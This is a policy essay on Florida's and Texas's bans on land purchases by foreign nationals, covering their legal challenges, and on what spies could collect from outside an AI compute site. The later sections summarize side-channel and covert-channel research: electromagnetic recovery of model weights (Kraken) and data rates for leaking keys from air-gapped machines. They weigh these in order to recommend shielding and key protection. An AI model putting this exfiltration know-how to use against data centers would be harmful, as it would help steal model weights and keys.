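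Showing resolve could also be useful. A land law might persuade Beijing that American officials are paying attention, or make a seller ask more questions about an unfamiliar buyer. Some front companies may not try to buy land if they expect more scrutiny. But a signal is most convincing when it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. These laws appeal to politicians partly because they are cheap and popular, but that also makes them weak evidence of resolve. Paying for years of investigations would be more convincing and would catch more spies.

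Qian thinks it is clearly in the interest of national security to limit foreign ownership near "strategic military and civilian facilities", which could well include a large compute site. She objects to a blanket ban on foreign ownership of farmland, so her objection is a weak argument against a narrow rule that covers the land around a few important data centers.

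## The case that foreign land bans are too broad and discriminate

Florida and Texas have passed much broader laws than the narrow rule Qian seems willing to accept. Florida's 2023 Senate Bill 264 (SB 264) and Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 17 (SB 17) restrict purchases of homes, farms and offices, and most of the land they cover is nowhere near a compute site. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped Chinese immigrants sue Florida, and a lawyer from the Chinese American Legal Defense Alliance represented Chinese immigrants in a similar suit against Texas.

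Critics' three main objections are that the laws stop people and purchases with no connection to a security risk, that they treat living in China or being a Chinese citizen as a sign of working for the Chinese government, and that sellers, agents and lenders will avoid Chinese Americans whom the laws exempt. Readers can check the first two against the text of the laws, but the third needs other evidence because it depends on how people in the housing market behave.

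### What the two laws prohibit

SB 264 applies to anyone "domiciled in a foreign country of concern" who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, according to the text quoted in an early order by the Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A person's domicile is roughly their permanent home, the place they mean to return to. Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law* lists seven countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria.

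Florida's law is toughest on people domiciled in China. For them it covers residential, commercial and agricultural property, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Eleventh Circuit Permits Florida Restrictions on Property Ownership by Certain Foreign Nationals* (2025), and it applies statewide. The main exemption lets someone buy one home on up to two acres if it is more than five miles from any military installation. According to Mondaq's *Federal appeals court concludes that Florida law prohibiting Florida real estate ownership*, the buyer needs proof of asylum or a visa that isn't limited to tourism, and must buy the home in their own name.

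People domiciled in the other six countries are banned from buying farmland and from buying most property within 10 miles of a military installation or critical infrastructure. The 2023 list of critical infrastructure includes power plants, seaports and airports but not data centers.

A buyer who breaks the law's rules on China commits a felony that carries up to five years in prison, and someone who knowingly sells to them can get a year in jail. The penalties for breaking the rules on the other six countries are lighter. Everyone who buys property in Florida, including Americans with no foreign ties, must also sign an affidavit that they comply with the law.

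SB 17 sets no distances at all. It covers every part of Texas, and its list of countries is currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2025), set out who can't buy. The ban covers the governments of those countries, companies with headquarters there, companies that those governments control, and companies that belong to any of these. It also covers five groups of individuals:

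- people domiciled in a listed country, although those who live lawfully in the US can still buy a home to live in
- citizens of a listed country who live in a third country and haven't become citizens there
- citizens of a listed country who are in the US unlawfully
- foreigners acting on behalf of a listed country
- members of a listed country's ruling party

The law exempts US citizens, permanent residents and leases shorter than a year. An individual who knowingly breaks it commits a state jail felony, which in Texas carries 180 days to two years in jail. The law firm Andrews Myers puts the civil penalty at up to $250,000 or half the property's market value, whichever is greater. The attorney general can also ask a court to appoint someone to sell the property.

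### Three buyers in Texas

Suppose three buyers each want property beside a compute site outside Dallas.

A US citizen whose parents came from China can buy whatever she likes. SB 17 doesn't apply to citizens, so she could buy a house, or a warehouse across the road from the servers. It wouldn't matter if she had once belonged to the Communist Party. (The exemption would also cover a citizen who was secretly helping Beijing.)

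A Chinese engineer on a work visa who intends to stay in Texas isn't domiciled in China and can buy a house. If he intends to return to Shanghai in three years, he probably is domiciled in China, but he can still buy a home to live in because he is in the United States lawfully. He couldn't buy a second one to rent out. If he is a member of the Communist Party, however, the law as written bars him from buying even his own home. The Party has about 100 million members, most of whom have nothing to do with intelligence work.

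The engineer who plans to go back might find it easier to buy a home than to rent one, though legislators probably didn't intend this. The exemption covers a "residence homestead", a tax category for people who own the home they live in, so it may not cover tenants. He could sign an eleven-month lease, but perhaps not a one-year lease. Peng Wang, a Chinese seminary student who challenged the law, told the court that most apartments near him required leases of at least a year.

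The third buyer, a Chinese state-owned company, can't buy the warehouse. If it bought it anyway for $2 million, it could face a $1 million penalty and lose the property. The same would apply if it bought through a subsidiary, as long as investigators could trace the ownership.

None of these answers would change if the compute site were 200 miles away. SB 17 stops the buyer that worries security officials most, but it applies regardless of what is next to the property.

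### People and places with no clear link to spying

Two law professors at Texas A&M, Fatma Marouf and Vanessa Casado Pérez, argue that the new laws don't achieve their stated goals and that their methods aren't rationally related to those goals. The Rural Reconciliation Project's *Marouf & Casado Pérez* summarizes their 2025 article, which considers national security, food security and absentee ownership. The complaint in a second lawsuit against SB 17 similarly argues that Texas hasn't identified any link between harm to national security and property ownership by Chinese citizens in general. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Faces Potential Class Action* (2025) quotes the complaint.

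Some purchases clearly fit this objection. An apartment in El Paso is no use to someone who wants to listen to a data center in Dallas. Florida's rules depend on distance for some buyers, but the buffers are very large. A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, so about 170 of them would equal the state's land area. Florida has more than 100 public airports alone. Many of the circles overlap or extend into the sea, but it isn't surprising that people who sued described the buffers as close to a statewide ban.

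Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, conceded to the court that people who live legally in Texas and want to stay "are no threat to the security of Texas or Texans". He also agreed that the law wouldn't stop them from buying investment properties. This reading makes the law much narrower than many people feared when the governor signed it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to work in Houston for a few years and then go home.

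Critics have a weaker case against the part of the law that covers foreign governments. A state-owned company has no obvious need for land near a sensitive site, and a court would have trouble calling a restriction on such companies racial discrimination. Even a law that covers far too many buyers can stop a few dangerous ones. To prove a narrower law better, critics need only show that it would stop most of the same dangerous buyers. That seems plausible for ordinary homes but less so for industrial buildings.

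Some critics come from outside civil rights groups. Texas Policy Research, which published *Texas SB 17 Enforcement Rules Explained*, opposed SB 17 because of its scope and its effect on property rights.

### When a home country stands in for a government

Supporters of the bans have a reason to care where a buyer lives. The Chinese government can arrest someone in Shanghai, or threaten to, more easily than someone in Houston. Domicile therefore indicates the government's power over a person better than ancestry does.

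But SB 17 also relies on citizenship. A Chinese citizen who has settled in Toronto can't buy property in Texas until she becomes a Canadian citizen, even if she left China to get away from its government. If she had settled in Houston instead, she could buy. Living in Canada doesn't obviously make her more dangerous to Texas.

Beijing might also pressure people through relatives who still live in China. It could do this to an American citizen as easily as to a visa holder, but the laws exempt citizens and so don't closely match the danger that supporters describe. Few critics would want states to fix this by restricting citizens too.

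Officials could instead investigate individual buyers, asking who paid for the property, who controls the company, and whether the buyer has worked for a foreign military or intelligence service. CFIUS reviews work roughly like this. But investigations are slow, and a good front company will have convincing answers. Banning a whole category of buyers takes little work, and the state doesn't have to prove anything about a buyer's intentions, which supporters find useful and critics think is unfair.

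Intentions still matter under SB 17 because domicile depends on whether a person plans to return to their home country. An honest student who says she will return to China may therefore face more restrictions than a spy who says he wants to stay in Texas permanently.

### Why agents might avoid buyers whom the law exempts

A US citizen named Li is exempt from both laws, but a landlord who sees only her name on an application doesn't know that. The landlord can ask for her passport or avoid the question by renting to someone else. If many landlords rent to someone else, the laws harm people they don't cover.

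In March 2026, Paxton proposed rules that would have made this more likely. They would have required agents, lenders, title companies, appraisers and others to report a deal if they knew, or should have known "after reasonable due diligence", that it broke SB 17. Paxton could have referred those who failed to report to their licensing bodies.

A coalition of these professionals objected in Texas Realtors' *Written Comments in Opposition to Proposed Rules* (2026) that a passport or driver's license doesn't show where someone is domiciled. An agent would have to find out whether the client planned to return to China or belonged to a banned organization, and which countries US intelligence officials had named in their last three annual threat assessments. The coalition predicted that agents would in practice look at clients' names, languages and birthplaces. An agent who asked only Chinese American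 or Iranian American clients for extra documents could break federal housing law while trying to obey the state's land law.

Even a small legal risk can also give agents and landlords a financial reason to turn people away. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent would earn $10,000 from a sale but expects that losing her license would cost her $1 million. If she thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that she will lose her license over the sale, she is better off turning the client away. A landlord with ten other applicants has even less to lose by rejecting one.

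The coalition doesn't oppose SB 17 itself. It told Paxton that it shared his commitment to protecting Texas's land and security, and Texas Realtors (2026) separately described the law as having "minimal impact" on people buying a home to live in. Because the coalition isn't trying to get rid of the law, its warning about discrimination is somewhat more persuasive. But its members also want to avoid paperwork and liability. In their illustration, each professional spends $500 on legal advice, which adds more than $4,000 to the cost of a sale. Neither the warning nor the illustration measures what agents have done.

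One advantage of Florida's affidavit is that every buyer has to sign it, so agents don't need to guess from someone's name whether to ask. Texas could require a similar form and tell agents they can rely on it unless they know it is false.

Paxton seems to want tougher enforcement. In October 2026 he proposed public reporting and a searchable property portal, according to WBAP's *Paxton Proposes Texas Property Portal To Track Foreign-Adversary Ownership* (2026). The portal could help investigators find front companies, but if it included owners who turned out to be exempt, it could also cast suspicion on people who had done nothing wrong.

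### The alien land laws

Critics often call SB 264 and SB 17 alien land laws, after laws from the early twentieth century. The ACLU of Florida's *Shen v. Simpson* argues that states used similar claims about national security to keep Chinese and Japanese immigrants from owning land.

California passed the most famous of these laws in 1913. It barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland and limited their leases to three years. Federal law at the time allowed only white immigrants and those of African descent to become citizens, so the California law applied to Japanese farmers but not Italian ones, without mentioning Japan or race. California made the law stricter in 1920, and other states copied it.

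In *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Washington State. The Terraces wanted to lease farmland to a Japanese farmer for five years. The court ruled that the state could forbid the lease, partly because the allegiance of people who own and use farmland could "affect the safety and power of the State itself". Supporters of today's bans make much the same argument about land near military bases.

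The Supreme Court limited these laws in *Oyama v. California* (1948). Kajiro Oyama, a Japanese immigrant, had paid for about eight acres of farmland and put it in the name of his son Fred, a US citizen. California presumed that the father was using his son to evade the law, and it tried to take the land while the family was away because of the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. The Court ruled that the state had discriminated against Fred because of where his father came from, but it didn't strike down the whole law.

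Four years later, in *Sei Fujii v. California* (1952), California's supreme court held 4–3 that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Fujii was a Japanese immigrant who had bought a lot in Los Angeles. But the decision bound only California, and the US Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Terrace*. Florida's constitution still allowed laws barring "aliens ineligible for citizenship" from owning land until voters removed the phrase in 2018, five years before SB 264.

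The comparison is strongest on wording, since both the old and new laws use neutral terms for a group that comes almost entirely from one place. China's 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreigners among about 1.4 billion people, so more than 99.9 percent of the people living there were Chinese nationals. The comparison is weaker on citizenship, because a Chinese immigrant today can become a permanent resident and then a citizen, while a Japanese farmer in 1913 remained subject to the ban however long he stayed.

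Getting permanent residence can take a long time. Yisi Wang, an actuary who joined the first suit against SB 17, had lived in the US for nearly sixteen years and had applied, but was still waiting for her turn. She already owned a home near Houston and wanted to buy an investment property.

*Oyama* could also matter again, because many parents in China help their children buy homes abroad. If Texas assumed that a citizen was acting as a front because her parents in China had paid for her house, she would have a good argument that the state was repeating California's mistake.

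### What the courts have decided

Neither lawsuit produced a final decision on whether a state can stop people domiciled in China from buying property. Both had problems with standing, the rule that people can sue only if a law harms them or is about to.

Four Chinese immigrants and a real estate company sued Florida over its foreign land ban in May 2023. A federal judge found that they had standing but refused to block the law, because he thought they would probably lose. In February 2024, three appeals judges temporarily stopped Florida from enforcing the law against two of the plaintiffs. But on November 4, 2025, an Eleventh Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Florida in *Shen v. Simpson*.

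The Eleventh Circuit ruled only on standing in the challenge to the purchase ban. It found that three of the four immigrants were domiciled in the US, so the ban didn't apply to them. The fourth, a student domiciled in China, hadn't shown she was about to buy any property. The dissenting judge disagreed about domicile, partly because two of the immigrants had temporary work visas, which might mean they couldn't legally plan to stay.

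The court did consider the merits of two smaller rules, the affidavit and a requirement that covered owners register property near military sites and critical infrastructure. It decided the plaintiffs would probably lose on both. But the court was deciding whether to block parts of the law early in the case, and it never decided whether the purchase ban was constitutional. Lewis Brisbois therefore goes too far in describing the decision as upholding the constitutionality of SB 264.

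The plaintiffs lost their challenge to SB 264, but ACLU's *Shen v. Simpson* emphasizes that the law's purchase ban doesn't apply to the three who intended to buy property. The plaintiffs later dropped the case. ACLU of Florida's page still describes SB 264 as prohibiting Chinese citizens who live, work and raise families in Florida from buying property there. That description is too broad after the ruling, because many of these people aren't domiciled in China.

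The first Texas case ended similarly. Paxton told the court that SB 17 didn't apply to the plaintiffs, and Yisi Wang dropped out because she no longer feared prosecution. The district court dismissed the case in August 2025. On appeal, according to Courthouse News, Justin Sadowsky of the Chinese American Legal Defense Alliance argued that Paxton's promise didn't bind him or any later attorney general. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected that argument in December. In *Wang v. Paxton*, Oldham (2025) wrote for the court that the law didn't cover Peng Wang because he had lived in Texas for sixteen years and had no plans to return to China. He added that judges presume officials act in good faith.

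Wang's student visa required him to leave the US eventually, but Oldham thought this was irrelevant. Wang might leave for Bolivia or Botswana, and the law would cover him only if he was domiciled in China or another listed country. The decision was based entirely on standing.

A second Texas case, *Huang v. Paxton*, had three new plaintiffs. The judge dismissed two of them because they didn't live in the US, as Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Survives Another Challenge* (2025) reports. He then paused the case to wait for the Fifth Circuit, according to Law360's *Huang et al v. Paxton* (2025).

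After these rulings, critics need an unusual plaintiff. Someone who has settled in Texas isn't covered by the law, and someone who lives abroad may not be able to sue. The best candidate might be a visa holder who lives in Texas, plans to return to China and has signed a contract to buy an investment property. That person would have to admit in court to attempting a purchase that could be a felony.

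### The legal arguments

The equal protection argument depends on how closely a court examines the law. If a law classifies people by race or national origin, the state must show that it has a very strong reason and that the law is narrowly written. Most other laws need only a rational connection to a legitimate goal.

The Eleventh Circuit used the easier test. It reasoned that being domiciled in China isn't the same as being of Chinese origin, since people from anywhere can live there. It accepted that the registration rule treats foreigners differently from citizens, but cited *Terrace* among the cases that give states more freedom over land. It also found too little evidence that legislators meant to discriminate, because the plaintiffs relied on a statement by one state senator.

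The dissenting judge thought later Supreme Court decisions had undermined *Terrace*. So did Judge Nancy Abudu, one of the three judges who ruled for two of the plaintiffs in 2024. According to ABA Journal's *Florida can't enforce law blocking real estate purchases by Chinese citizens*, she thought SB 264 probably violated equal protection. Critics may have to take this argument to the Supreme Court, since lower courts can't overrule *Terrace*.

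The federal Fair Housing Act may be more useful to challengers. It forbids discrimination by national origin in housing, and the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a policy can violate the Act by having an unjustified discriminatory effect, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The near-total overlap between living in China and being Chinese therefore matters more than it does under equal protection. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim against Florida's affidavit and registration rules because neither stops anyone from buying a home. The purchase ban does, so that reasoning wouldn't defeat a claim against it.

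But the act covers only housing, so if critics won on this argument alone, states could still stop a Chinese company from buying a warehouse beside a compute site. That might be reasonable, since an industrial building is usually better cover for spying equipment than a house.

The third argument is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Critics say that Congress created CFIUS to decide which foreign investments are dangerous, and that fifty states with their own blacklists would interfere with its work. They rely on *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's penalties for companies that did business with Burma because they interfered with Congress's own sanctions.

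The judges who temporarily protected the two Florida plaintiffs in 2024 thought this argument would probably succeed. The 2025 majority disagreed about the registration and affidavit rules, which collect information but don't prohibit deals. It left open whether federal law overrides the purchase ban. The argument may be harder to win in Texas because the Fifth Circuit has allowed the state's separate law on Chinese-linked energy investments.

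A successful lawsuit against Texas's SB 17 could also leave some visa holders with fewer rights. If a court strikes down any of the law's bans on individuals, a backup clause requires the court to read the law as barring every foreigner domiciled in a listed country. The clause doesn't repeat the exemption for people buying a home to live in. Another court might refuse to read the clause this way, however.

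### How the states defend the laws

Florida and Texas argue that their laws target foreign governments and have nothing to do with race. Both exempt citizens and permanent residents of every ancestry, and both cover several countries. Texas bases its list on assessments by the Director of National Intelligence rather than on legislators' own preferences. But the governor can add countries, and Florida has harsher rules for China than for the other six countries it covers. AALDEF, an Asian American civil rights group, calls those rules "especially draconian". Florida could answer that China is the most capable of the seven at espionage, which is a good reason for stricter limits on its government but a weaker one for longer prison terms for home buyers.

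Texas also argues that states have always controlled who can acquire their land, and that CFIUS has limited authority and "scarce resources". The Cheyenne case supports the point about CFIUS's limits, since CFIUS learned about the mine from a tip. However, a state could report suspicious deals to CFIUS, as Microsoft did.

Judges usually avoid second-guessing officials about security, which makes sense because judges can't evaluate secret intelligence very well. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that concerns about national security, land and food lay behind SB 264, and the easier legal test it applied didn't require Florida to prove that any Chinese buyer had spied. So when a court upholds such a law, that is poor evidence that the law makes anyone safer. State legislators generally see little secret intelligence themselves, so there is less reason to defer to them than to the president.

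SB 17 survived partly because the state's lawyer insisted that it didn't apply to the people who sued, but supporters treat the rulings as a full endorsement. Power 107's *Fifth Circuit squashes challenge to Texas ban on foreign land purchase* quotes Cole Hefner, who cosponsored the law in the Texas House, as saying the judges had "delivered a major win for the people of Texas".

### How much harm have the laws done?

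The best evidence of harm comes from people who were trying to buy or rent property when the laws passed. One Florida plaintiff was buying a home at the time and told AALDEF of being "extremely worried ever since". The real estate company in the case, Multi-Choice Realty, mostly serves Chinese-speaking clients and says the law hurt its business. In Texas, Peng Wang worried that he would have to keep moving between expensive short-term rentals.

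These accounts are believable, but they can't show how common the problem is, because lawyers choose plaintiffs whom the law seems to affect badly. Still, they are evidence that a law can cause trouble for people it doesn't cover. The ruling that SB 264's purchase ban didn't apply to three of the plaintiffs came almost two and a half years after the Florida lawsuit began. During that time a cautious buyer had good reason to wait, since misunderstanding the word "domiciled" could have meant prison.

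The Regulatory Review's *Legal Battle Looms Over Texas Property Restrictions* mentions reports that some foreign companies halted ventures in Texas, possibly in response to the law. This could be a harm or, if any of the companies were fronts for espionage, a benefit.

Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that the shortage of plaintiffs with standing may mean the laws aren't yet affecting many purchases. That is possible, but several of the plaintiffs failed because judges read the laws narrowly, and other people may have given up on a purchase without telling anyone. A visa holder might be reluctant to sue a state while waiting for permanent residence.

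The claim that agents and landlords avoid Chinese Americans is the easiest to test. Researchers could send landlords emails that are identical except for the sender's name, which would be Chinese in one group and non-Chinese in the other. If landlords answered 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, about 400 emails in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Showing that SB 17 caused the difference would take more emails, because researchers would need to compare Texas with a state that has no such law, ideally before and after the law took effect.

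Federal mortgage records could help show whether Florida's law deters Chinese American home buyers it doesn't cover. The records include whether an applicant identifies as Chinese, so researchers could check whether applications from this group fell after July 2023 compared with those in similar states. The records don't include citizenship, but a large fall would be hard to explain by visa holders alone, since most Chinese American home buyers are probably citizens or permanent residents.

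Texas legislators may soon have reason to ask for this evidence. Ron Reynolds, a Democratic state representative, told a business meeting in Houston in November 2026 that he would file a bill to repeal SB 17, according to Southern News Group's *德州州議員 Ron Reynolds 宣布將提案廢除 SB 17* (2026).

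## What can be collected from outside the fence

Even if courts uphold the land laws, keeping spies off a property denies them only what they could have collected from it. From land beside a compute site, a spy could record the emanations of ordinary equipment, receive covert signals from something already planted inside, tap a wireless or fiber link, or watch and listen. Researchers have tested most of these methods, but usually across a desk or a room and with a single computer. The distance from the fence and a building full of chips make some of the methods much harder but barely affect others.

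### What working chips give off

A chip draws more current for some operations than for others, and changing currents produce magnetic and radio signals. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which are widely used for AI, are noisier than ordinary processors. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) attributes this to their higher power use and the amount of data they move.

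An eavesdropper can more easily learn what kind of work a chip is doing than the numbers it is working on. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable. From one query, they could reconstruct the type, order and size of the layers in the network running on the chip. The signal depended on the kind of operation, not the specific values, so it revealed the network's design but not its weights. *Clairvoyance*, a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues, picked up the designs of image-recognition networks from farther away and through obstacles.

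Network equipment leaks in a similar way. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a server's network card and tried to distinguish eight kinds of traffic, including normal browsing and several sorts of attack. They scored about 81 out of 100 on a measure that counts each kind equally. The probe couldn't read the contents of the traffic. The paper proposes it as a tool for defenders to detect attacks without trusting the server's own software.

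### The Kraken experiment

A spy who wants a model's weights needs a signal that depends on them. The most relevant test, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), looked for this signal first from right above a chip and then from up to a meter away.

A spy who knows what data went into a chip can try to work out one weight from recordings of the chip's radio signal, called traces. For each value the weight could have, the spy predicts how much power the chip would use on each input, then compares these predictions with the traces. The right value should match best, although it can take a huge number of traces before the match stands out from the noise.

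At close range, with a probe over the exposed chip of a small Nvidia computer, the attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network. A typical weight took 100,000 to 300,000 traces, though combining several signals from each trace cut this to about 10,000 in one case. The researchers made the task easier by choosing inputs that were mostly zeros, so that only one unknown weight affected the result at a time.

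For the distant test, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming GPU. They placed an antenna 100 centimeters from the chip, with a sheet of glass in between. They ran 4,000 inputs 500 times each, producing 2 million traces, and averaged the repeats of each input to reduce noise.

They then tried to identify one weight. The chip multiplies eight inputs by eight weights and adds up the results, so they assumed they already knew the first seven weights and looked for the eighth. This left 5,106 possible values. They ran the test once in each of three grids of weights in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one grid, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

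Random guessing would have ranked the correct value around 2,550th on average, so information about the weights was reaching the antenna. But the experimenters identified only one weight out of three, and only after assuming the values of seven others. Without knowing any of those seven, they would have had to consider up to about 22 trillion combinations for a single weight. They would also have had to hold part of the calculation constant, which is hard to do with a language model.

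Horvath and colleagues point out that a spy may not need to steal every weight. Many companies take a free model and adjust a small set of weights, so a spy could download the original and steal only the adjustments. This doesn't help much against a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose most valuable models aren't available to download.

The antenna was much better at detecting how busy the chip was. The traces clearly showed how many tokens (chunks of text) the model had generated, and larger batches took visibly longer. A spy at this distance could therefore learn something about a chip's workload long before learning anything useful about the model's weights.

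Horvath and colleagues describe their distant attack as a proof of concept. They say that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical" and that metal shielding would stop it. A working data center would also be a harder target than their test, since an outsider generally doesn't know every input or get to run each one 500 times.

### What happens at 100 meters

A spy beyond a fence might be 100 meters from the nearest chip instead of 1 meter. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the spy would receive 10,000 times less power. Averaging more traces can make up for a weak signal, but the number of traces needed is proportional to the noise power divided by the signal power. If most of the noise comes from the receiver itself, a spy with the same antenna needs about 10,000 times as many traces.

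An attack like Kraken would need 20 billion traces instead of 2 million. At 100 usable traces a second (an invented figure), collecting them would take more than six years instead of less than six hours. From a farm a mile away, the power would fall by a factor of about 2.6 million, and the same attack would take more than a thousand years.

This calculation assumes that nothing stands between the chip and the antenna, that the spy still knows the inputs, and that the weights stay the same throughout. Walls and metal cabinets would make collection harder. Weights change at every step of training, so a spy can't keep averaging for years while a model is being trained. A finished model's weights stay the same while customers use it, but the company will probably replace the model before those years are up.

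Other assumptions overstate the spy's difficulty. If most of the noise at 1 meter comes from the chip and not the receiver, then moving away weakens the noise along with the signal, and the first few meters hinder the spy less than calculated. A spy can also search the same traces for many different weights, so stealing a thousand weights doesn't take a thousand times as many traces.

The spy could also use a bigger antenna. If the original has an effective collecting area of 10 by 10 centimeters, making up for a 10,000-fold loss would take 100 square meters, or a dish about 11 meters across. That won't fit in a van, but it could fit in a warehouse with walls that let radio waves through. This possibility is probably the best physical reason to care who owns neighboring buildings.

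Even a large dish would have trouble separating one chip from its neighbors. At the wavelength Horvath and colleagues used, about 12 centimeters, an 11-meter dish 100 meters away can't distinguish anything much smaller than a meter across, and an area that size in a server hall could hold dozens of chips. An ordinary antenna would pick up the whole hall. If 10,000 similar chips were running at about the same distance, the target would supply only one ten-thousandth of the power the antenna received. A better receiver wouldn't remove the other signals, because they come from the other chips.

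Thousands of chips working together on one model sometimes perform the same kind of operation at once, which could make the overall timing of the work easier to detect from outside. But the chips usually work on different data or hold different parts of the model, so the weights would still be very hard to separate from the combined signal.

Shielding is a much better defense than distance. A metal enclosure that let through one-millionth of the signal would weaken it as much as moving the antenna from 1 meter to 1 kilometer away. The company can build the enclosure itself, and shielding works against neighbors of any nationality.

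The main drawback is timing. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report (Harris and Harris, 2025), builders have to plan for many of the standard TEMPEST protections from the start because they can't retrofit an existing data center to the right standard. These protections include shielding, fiber instead of copper cables, enough space between sensitive equipment and ventilation ducts, and controlled zones around sensitive areas. A company with an unshielded site might benefit from more distance, but it could get that by buying the surrounding land itself.

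### Whether a state could take the weights directly

A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up a terabyte. Even with a perfect signal, a spy would need about 254 years to receive them at a thousand bits a second, 93 days at a million and 2.2 hours at a billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the size of a full set of weights would make stealing it through a side channel impractical.

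Harris and Harris are less sure, and think it is "plausible" that some rival states can use emanations or other side channels to extract weights directly "under certain conditions". They say TEMPEST technology may be far more advanced than most people realize, but the passage that seems to contain their evidence is redacted. The one example they could share is a live demonstration in which someone reconstructed the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power use, which is the same sort of information the $3 sensor recovered.

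Their claim deserves some weight because they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers, and governments keep their best techniques secret. But readers can't check it, and its plausibility depends heavily on what the "certain conditions" are. A sensor inside a server cabinet might plausibly do far better than anything researchers have published, but extracting a trillion weights from across a road would be much more surprising.

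Physics doesn't completely rule out collecting a model's weights from outside the fence. The maximum data rate of a noisy channel is its bandwidth multiplied by log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power). Horvath and colleagues recorded a band 2 million hertz wide. If the noise were 100 times stronger than the signal, that band could carry at most about 29,000 bits a second, and collecting a trillion weights at that rate would take almost nine years. A receiver that covered a billion hertz under the same conditions could in theory collect them in about six days.

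However, this limit applies to a sender that encodes the data as efficiently as possible. A chip doing ordinary work doesn't encode its weights for transmission, and its signals mix them with the inputs and everything else it is doing. The real rate would be far lower, and Kraken's results suggest that it is tiny even at one meter.

An encryption key is a much more realistic target because it is small. The strongest case for listening near a compute site is that a spy who had already copied a company's encrypted weights over the internet would need only the key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also single out keys and passwords as things that side channels could plausibly reveal. Companies can reduce the danger by keeping keys in shielded, tamper-resistant hardware and using different keys for different pieces of data.

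### When something inside is already sending

A covert channel avoids much of this difficulty because planted software or hardware can send selected data repeatedly in a clear signal. But the spy must first plant it. Nearly all the published experiments start with the researchers' own software already running on the target computer, so they show how secrets could leave an air-gapped machine but not how a spy would get the software onto it.

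In the newest example, *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) made a computer send data slowly by changing the power state of its USB devices. A phone charging from the computer received 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second, and someone watching a USB mouse could receive 1 bit a second. They also picked up the signal by radio, but with the antenna touching the cable. They suggest the method only for short secrets such as keys.

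Radio can reach much farther. In *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues used a computer's video cable as a transmitter. Ordinary commercial receivers picked up the signal from up to 87.5 meters away, or at up to 21,600 bits a second, but not both at once. An older experiment, *LED-it-GO* (2017), sent up to 4,000 bits a second by blinking a hard drive's light. This method works at any distance where a camera can see the light clearly.

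The table shows the highest published rates for several covert channels, with the time each would take to send a 256-bit key and a trillion 8-bit weights. The highest rate and the longest distance usually come from different tests.

| Signal | Highest rate | Distance or receiver | 256-bit key | Trillion weights | Source for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 114 million years | *LED-it-GO* |
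| USB power changes | 1 bit a second | Line of sight | 4 minutes | 254,000 years | Choi and colleagues |
| Radio from memory chips, long range | 14 bits a second | 40–137 m | 18 seconds | 18,000 years | Sun and colleagues |
| Changes in mains current | 1,000 bits a second | Sensor on electrical wiring | 0.3 seconds | 254 years | Choi and colleagues |
| Hard drive light | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight | 0.06 seconds | 63 years | *LED-it-GO* |
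| Radio from a video cable | 21,600 bits a second | Up to 87.5 m | 0.01 seconds | 12 years | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio from memory chips, short range | 300,000 bits a second | Under 3 m | 0.001 seconds | 309 days | Sun and colleagues |

These numbers are rough. *LED-it-GO* gives a rate of 4,800 bits a second for one radio channel that uses a USB connection, while Choi and colleagues list the same channel at 160 to 640. The tests also used ordinary computers. The most impressive long-range result may not apply to a rack of AI servers, which usually has no monitor or video cable attached.

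Still, none of these channels could carry a large model from beyond a fence in a reasonable time, but several could carry a key from there in seconds. They could also carry the code for a method. A 10-kilobyte file contains 80,000 bits, which would take 80 seconds at a thousand bits a second. If a company had adjusted only 10 million weights in a free model, the video cable could send the changes in about an hour at its top rate.

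A spy who uses a covert channel may not have to own or rent anything nearby. Sun and colleagues used receivers for LoRa, a cheap long-range radio system used in devices like environmental sensors and pet trackers. Many LoRa receivers pass messages on to the internet, and outsiders can use some of them freely. Planted software could in principle send a key to a stranger's receiver down the road, which would forward it to a spy on another continent. The receiver could also be an employee's phone or, in a shared data center, another tenant's equipment within the 3-meter range of the fastest channel in the table.

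Signals can also travel into a facility. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, showed that malicious code can turn a simple circuit board with no radio into a receiver. Their board picked up messages from tens of meters away at up to 100,000 bits a second. A nearby spy could use this to send new instructions to planted software that had no other contact with the outside world. The attack still requires getting the code onto the device first, and they tested a small controller board, not an AI server. But data centers contain many small controllers, for example in cooling and power equipment.

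The best defense against covert channels is to keep out the planted software they depend on. Shielding stops the radio channels, and covering a blinking light or a window stops the optical ones. For sites that face capable foreign governments, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend banning outside devices from secure areas and monitoring for unexpected radio signals. Choi and colleagues suggest that companies also log changes in USB power, which security software often ignores.

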